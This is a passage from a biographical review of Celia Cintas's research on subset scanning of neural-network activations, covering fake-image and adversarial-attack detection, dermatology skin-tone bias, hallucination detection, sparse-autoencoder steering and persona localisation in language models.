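Group scanning almost always detected whether a batch contained synthetic faces (AUC 0.999), but picking out the right faces was harder. When half of a batch was synthetic, 94.1% of the images the scan selected were synthetic, and it found 90.0% of the synthetic ones. When only a tenth was synthetic, it still found 93.8% of them, but fewer than half of its selections were correct. In a batch of 100 with 10 synthetic faces, this would mean about 9 correct selections and 10 false alarms. The team recommended scanning images individually when so few are synthetic.

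Cintas and colleagues' scan found 99.9% of real photographs that a GAN had edited, for example by changing the hair colour. Two existing detectors, FakeSpotter and AutoGAN, found 86.5% and 56.7%. FakeSpotter was better on wholly synthetic faces, finding 98.7% with fewer false alarms. Cintas and colleagues nonetheless wrote that their method consistently outperformed both detectors.

The method also needs a suitable network to scan. A person who receives a suspicious picture usually doesn't know which GAN made it or have that GAN's discriminator. The team therefore also scanned two general classifiers of fake images and obtained AUCs of 0.941 and 0.994. This approach works without knowing the source, but someone must first train the classifier on labelled fakes.

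### "Creative" images

Cintas then used the same search to look for anomalies that people might want. Her co-authors on *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-Based Subset Scanning* (2022) included Tadesse, Speakman, and Payel Das and Pin-Yu Chen of IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. Das had earlier helped to devise a way of making an image generator more inventive by finding units that are normally quiet and switching some of them on. Nine people had labelled the resulting images of digits and clothing as creative or not, and the team tested whether it could identify the creative ones from activations.

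For groups of images, the AUC was between 0.949 and 0.998, even when only a tenth of the images were creative. Searching the pixels instead gave an AUC of 0.713 to 0.791 at that proportion, so the activations held information that was harder to find in the finished pictures. For single images, the AUC was only 0.531 to 0.626, little better than guessing.

It is unclear how much of this has to do with creativity. The generator made its inventive images by switching on quiet units, and the scan looks for unusually active units, so it may partly have detected the intervention. In a separate trial, ten volunteers looked at three sets of eleven images from a generator of paintings and judged 78% of them creative on average. Cintas and colleagues gave no such figure for images that the scan had not selected, so it is hard to know whether 78% is high.

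### Unusual inputs and harmful ones

Cintas brought these strands together in *A tale of adversarial attacks & out-of-distribution detection stories in the activation space*, a talk at a workshop of the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). She wrote in the abstract that most models are built on the assumption that data in use will be of the same kind as the training data. An out-of-distribution input breaks this assumption because it is of a kind absent from the training data, and the model may still assign it to a familiar category with high confidence. She listed attacks, new categories, generated content and noise as possible causes of such inputs.

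All of these can produce a high score, so a user can't tell from the score alone whether an input is harmful. The same search flagged an attack in one study and a creative picture in another. The search also returns the group of units responsible, and Cintas and colleagues hoped in 2020 that these units would help explain what was wrong. In these early studies, though, they mainly plotted the units or marked pixels in a picture, and a person still had to decide what the anomaly meant.

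The method also depends on a good sample of normal data. If a hospital or a factory changes its cameras, ordinary pictures may look anomalous until somebody records new activations. Anomalies hidden in the sample could make later ones look normal. The IJCAI team tested a related problem by mixing altered images into the autoencoder's training data. With 9% of the training images altered, the first-layer AUC for one attack on clothing images fell from 0.964 to 0.823. But the 7,000 images that defined normal behaviour were still clean, so this doesn't show how much contamination in that sample the method could tolerate.

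The team's main argument that subset scanning would work on new attacks was that it needs only normal data, not examples of old attacks. A detector trained on labelled attacks may recognise only those. By 2023, Rateike, Cintas and colleagues were relying on the same property in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* to search language models for patterns they had not specified in advance. However, the scan can detect a new attack only if the attack disturbs the activations in the chosen layer, and the weak result on Lingvo suggests that some attacks disturb them much less than others.

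An attacker who knows about the scan could also try to keep the activations looking normal. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that it would take a lot of computation, because the attacker would have to pass the scan in every layer and for every candidate group. The attack on Lingvo already took about ten hours per recording on a machine with two graphics processors, without trying to evade detection. The team added that the defender could choose the highest permitted threshold at random, which would force the attacker to prepare for many possibilities. These arguments are reasonable, but the team did not build such an attack to test them, and computing has become cheaper since 2020.

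## Medical images, language models and her present role

Since about 2019, Cintas has also worked on medical images, mostly photographs of skin. A dermatology model may fail on a patient whose skin colour or disease was rare in its training data. She told the IEEE Signal Processing Society in 2024 that real clinics have different devices, diverse patients and sometimes diseases that were absent from the model's training data.

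### Skin tone and unfamiliar diseases

Her first studies of this problem counted how often dark skin appeared at all. Kinyanjui, Odonga, Cintas and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets*, estimated skin tone with the individual typology angle,

ITA = arctan((L − 50)/b) × 180/π,

where L is the lightness of the skin in the image, from 0 to 100, and b is its yellowness. Skin with L = 70 and b = 15 has an angle of about 53°, which counts as light. If L drops to 40, the angle is about −34°, which counts as dark.

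Dark skin was under-represented in both public collections they measured, ISIC 2018 and SD-136. Their classifier's accuracy showed no trend with skin tone. This is weak evidence that the classifier was fair, because a difference is hard to detect with so few dark-skinned examples and the angle is only a rough estimate of skin tone. They called for tests on more representative collections.

Cintas and her colleagues later used an automated tool to analyse skin tones in four medical textbooks. She told the Signal Processing Society that brown and black skin made up only 10.5% of the skin images. Doctors learn to recognise diseases from such books, so she hoped that educators and publishers would use the tool to check their own material.

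The other strand of this work dealt with images unlike any in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (Kim, Tadesse, Cintas and colleagues, 2021) combined the search of activations with small changes to the input image. In 2024 Assala Benmalek, Cintas and others brought the two strands together by studying how skin tone affects the detection of unfamiliar images. Cintas's dblp page lists one paper on this, from the biomedical imaging conference ISBI, and IBM Research lists another from MICCAI, the conference on medical image computing.

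Skin tone could matter here because a detector has to learn what is normal from a sample. Suppose the sample has 950 images of light skin and 50 of dark skin, and the detector's threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 5% of them, or 50 images. If 25 of those show dark skin, the detector wrongly flags half of the dark-skin images and fewer than 3% of the light-skin ones, a difference that the overall rate of 5% would not show.

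However, skin tone may not be the main reason that dermatology models fail in new places. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026), a study by other researchers, tested a model trained on skin cancer images. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies in each category, fell from 0.62 to 0.21 on unfamiliar conditions. The gap between skin tones within the same disease was only 0.10 to 0.18, and it did not consistently favour light or dark skin. With a general dermatology model as the starting point, about ten labelled examples per category were enough to recover most of the attainable performance. If this holds elsewhere, detecting unfamiliar diseases is at least as important as balancing skin tones, though a hospital would need to do both.

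### Contraception in sub-Saharan Africa

Cintas has kept up some of the public health work that first brought her to Nairobi. She co-authored *Using Causal Inference to Investigate Contraceptive Discontinuation in Sub-Saharan Africa*, which Victor Akinwande and colleagues presented at IJCAI in 2024. According to dblp, she was first author of a 2020 paper on a decision platform for the same subject.

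Researchers use causal inference to estimate what would change if people did something differently. This is harder than comparing groups. For example, if women who use one contraceptive method tend to live further from a clinic, more of them may stop using it because of the distance. Someone who only compared the groups would conclude that the method was the cause, and a health ministry that replaced it would achieve little.

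### False statements in activations

In the 2023 study of hallucinations, by which they meant factual errors, Rateike and colleagues applied subset scanning to language models, neural networks trained to predict text. They fed the models true sentences, such as "Nakuru is a city in Kenya", and false ones, such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya", and searched the activations for an anomalous group. As before, the scan needed only normal examples, here true sentences. The team argued that labelled anomalies are expensive to collect and that labelling harmful text can distress the people doing it.

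In her earlier scans, Cintas had looked for activations that were extreme in one direction. False sentences raised some activations and lowered others, so the team scanned each direction separately and combined the sentences that the two scans selected.

Each test had 800 sentences, of which 80 were false. Selecting sentences at random would therefore give a precision (the share of selected sentences that are false) of about 0.10. On BERT, an early language model, no scan had a precision above 0.114. On OPT, a larger model with 32 layers, the two-direction scan reached 0.45 at layer 20, with a recall (the share of false sentences found) of 0.605. It selected about 107 sentences, 48 of them false. A classifier trained on 1,739 false sentences had a higher recall, 0.742, but a lower precision, 0.33.

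The results depended heavily on the choice of scan. Another version, which treated both kinds of extreme value together, had a precision of no more than 0.16 on OPT, and without labels a user could not have known which version to trust. The sentences also came from a dataset, not from the models' own answers, so the study tested whether false sentences can be detected from the activations they produce. It did not test whether the method can detect when a model is making something up.

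### Steering a model towards a topic

Cintas and Speakman next tried changing activations as well as searching them. Their co-author Ananya Joshi, of Carnegie Mellon University, did the work as an intern at IBM. *Enabling Precise Topic Alignment in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Joshi, Cintas and Speakman, 2025) describes their method. They wrote it up in September 2024 and published the paper without updating it for later research.

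A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, so changing it can have unexpected effects. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that represents a layer's activations using a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each of these units corresponds to one concept. Other researchers had already steered models by setting selected units to high values, but someone had to find the right units and choose the values, and a bad choice produced garbled text.

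Joshi and colleagues automated this. They ran a large, varied collection of prompts through the autoencoder and recorded which prompts activated each unit. They gave each unit a score between 0 and 1 based on how close in meaning those prompts were to a few sample texts on the desired topic. A high score is meant to indicate a relevant unit, but the formula as printed gives the least relevant unit the highest score, presumably by mistake.

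The scores determine which units stay active. Suppose three units have values of 10, 8 and 6 and scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the autoencoder keeps two. Normally it would keep the first two. Multiplying the values by the scores gives 2, 4 and 5.4, so it keeps the second and third instead. These units pass on their original values of 8 and 6, which avoids the garbling that large artificial values can cause.

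With medical prompts, the method scored 0.5 for the acceptability of its language, compared with 0.25 for fine-tuning (further training of the model itself). Preparation took 62 seconds instead of 333.6, but generating text took about one extra second per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the team used ready-made autoencoders, which take a lot of computing to train. They tested it on GPT-2 and Gemma, the only open models they knew of at the time with published sparse autoencoders. Joshi and colleagues noted that switching off a topic's unit does not necessarily produce the opposite of that topic, since truth and lies, for instance, have separate units.

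### Fourteen personas

Cintas's most detailed study of language models is about personas, the sets of human characteristics, values and beliefs that a model can represent. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) looked for personas in Llama 3 8B Instruct, IBM's Granite 7B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. Cintas and Rateike shared first authorship, and the other co-authors were Speakman and IBM Research Europe's Erik Miehling and Elizabeth Daly. They presented the paper at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society.

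They studied 14 personas:

- **Personality:** agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness, extraversion and neuroticism.
- **Ethics:** virtue ethics, cultural relativism, deontology (the view that acts are right or wrong in themselves), utilitarianism and moral nihilism.
- **Politics:** conservative, liberal, anti-immigration and anti-LGBTQ-rights.

For each persona, the team took 300 matching and 300 non-matching statements from an existing collection that another language model had written and labelled. For extraversion, "Lively, adventurous, willing to take risks" is a match and "I am quiet and don't socialize much" is not. A statement that doesn't match one persona doesn't necessarily match its apparent opposite. The team ran each statement through the models and kept the 4,096 activations for its last token at each of the 32 layers.

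To compare layers, they reduced the activations with principal component analysis and measured the distance between matching and non-matching statements. In all three models the distance was largest in layers 20 to 31, and Llama's last layer usually gave the clearest separation. These are Llama's figures for agreeableness.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the groups' centres | 0.403 | 27.57 |
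| Silhouette score (higher is better) | 0.500 | 0.792 |
| Calinski–Harabasz score (higher is better) | 340.6 | 3,264.5 |
| Davies–Bouldin score (lower is better) | 0.731 | 0.326 |

The distance grew 68-fold, but this exaggerates the change, because activations in such models tend to grow from layer to layer. Scale does not affect the other three measures. The silhouette score compares a statement's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the other group, b, using the formula (b − a)/max(a, b). If a is 2 and b is 10, the score is 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 if every distance becomes 50 times larger. The Calinski–Harabasz score is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them. It uses squared distances, so its 9.6-fold rise means the gap roughly tripled relative to the spread of each group.

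The personas separate further in late layers, but the two groups were already fairly distinct in layer 1. The finding that large differences appear only in the last third of the layers is based mainly on the raw distances.

### Shared and distinct activations

The team then used subset scanning on Llama's last layer to find the activations most typical of each persona, with the non-matching statements as the reference. The scan also selected statements, with precision ranging from 0.768 for deontology to almost 1 for openness, and recall from 0.757 for neuroticism to 0.998 for agreeableness. In the longer version of the paper, Cintas and colleagues add that a classifier given only the selected activations did as well as one given all 4,096.

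They next counted how many activations the personas in each topic had in common.

| Topic | Shared by all its personas | Found in only one persona |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics (five personas) | 719 (17.55%) | 15 to 57 |
| Politics (four personas) | 386 (9.42%) | 84 to 227 |
| Personality (five personas) | 312 (7.62%) | 62 to 209 |

Cintas and colleagues concluded that ethical views overlap heavily and that political views occupy more distinct places. The first conclusion is well supported, since personality also has five personas but shares less than half as many activations. The second is weaker because politics has only four personas, which makes an activation more likely to be unique. The largest overlap in politics was also between the conservative and liberal personas, so many of the selected activations may relate to politics in general.

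A harder test supports the same conclusion. When the scan had to distinguish one persona's statements from those of other personas in the same topic, its precision was only 0.573 for liberal and about 0.47 for conservative. It worked well for four of the 14 personas, including opposition to LGBTQ rights (0.974) and moral nihilism (0.962). The scan separated whole topics much more easily, with a precision of at least 0.885.

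The team acknowledged that the statements were in English, mainly reflected Western views and US politics, and came from a language model, which may write differently from people who hold these beliefs. They also found only correlations, and left it to future work to test whether changing the activations would change the model's answers.

### Late layers or middle layers?

Several papers from 2026 also look for personas inside language models, and some of them point to middle layers. They mostly measure different things.

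The closest comparison is *DPN-LE* (2026), which used the same Llama model and the same five personality traits. High and low levels of a trait began to form separate clusters at layer 12, and the separation increased in deeper layers. Cintas and colleagues found the same direction of change, but in their results it became visible much later. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) counted the units that govern how personality is expressed and found the highest concentrations in the middle and final layers.

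In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three larger models play 275 roles, such as a jester or an editor, and averaged the activations over the words of their answers. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the models' usual helpful assistant. Pushing the activations away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on other identities. Lu and colleagues mostly used the middle layer, which they chose in advance rather than by comparing layers to find where roles differ most. Their models were also acting out a persona, whereas Cintas's were only processing a sentence that such a person might say.

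In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) cite the finding about late layers and partly support it. They used sparse autoencoders to study Gemma 3 4B as an ordinary assistant, as a storyteller and in four roles, including a janitor and a dog. The roles kept much of what characterised the assistant but diverged from it more in deeper layers. The number of features for particular concepts, such as animals or teaching, rose from 2 at layer 9 to 24 at layer 17 and 42 at layer 22. The model has 34 layers, so these results give little evidence about the last third. Danilov and colleagues left out layer 29 because steering there had little effect on the text.

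The layer with the clearest difference may therefore be a poor place to intervene. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that steering strongly amplified a trait only at particular attention layers, the parts of the model that bring in information from other tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering worked at layer 14. A change there can still affect all the later layers, while a change in the last layer has almost no processing left to influence. Both results can be true if a persona takes shape in the middle of the network and its effects accumulate towards the end. Cintas and colleagues hoped their findings would help people control personas more precisely, and the steering results suggest trying the middle layers first.

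### Present post and public statements

In June 2026, IBM Research's page described Cintas as a research scientist in the AI science team of its Kenya laboratory, working on health in developing countries and on subset scanning of generative models. The heading of the Signal Processing Society's 2024 profile gives her title as "Staff Research Scientist", as does *Celia Cintas*, an undated speaker profile from Khipu, a Latin American AI meeting. The biography in the Society's profile uses only "Research Scientist", so the two titles probably refer to the same post.

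She has also helped run conferences, as she did earlier for SciPy. She was a workshop co-chair at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, a diversity co-chair for ISBI in 2023 and 2024, and African workshop co-chair for MICCAI 2024 in Marrakesh. With Islem Rekik, Ehsan Adeli and Sang Hyun Park, she edited the 2022 to 2025 proceedings of PRIME, a MICCAI workshop on predictive intelligence in medicine. Ghada Zamzmi joined them for the 2023 proceedings.

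Her public statements on AI are mostly about making it work for the people who use it. In the 2024 interview she recommended working with experts in the relevant field and looking early for ways a system might fail. She also warned that advice from successful scientists suffers from survivorship bias, and saw a wider range of role models as a remedy.

The persona paper goes further into politics and governance. Cintas and colleagues wrote that an undetected political or moral leaning in a language model could favour some viewpoints and deepen polarisation. In their view, responsible governance requires knowing what a model encodes and being able to control what it produces. They added that the same knowledge could help someone manipulate a model, and asked who should decide which personas are desirable.

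Cintas also co-authored *FUTURE-AI* (2023), an international consensus guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare, with dozens of other researchers. Her co-authorship shows that she supports the guideline as a whole, but not which parts she proposed or cares about most. In her published interviews, she does not discuss catastrophic risks from AI or government regulation of it.
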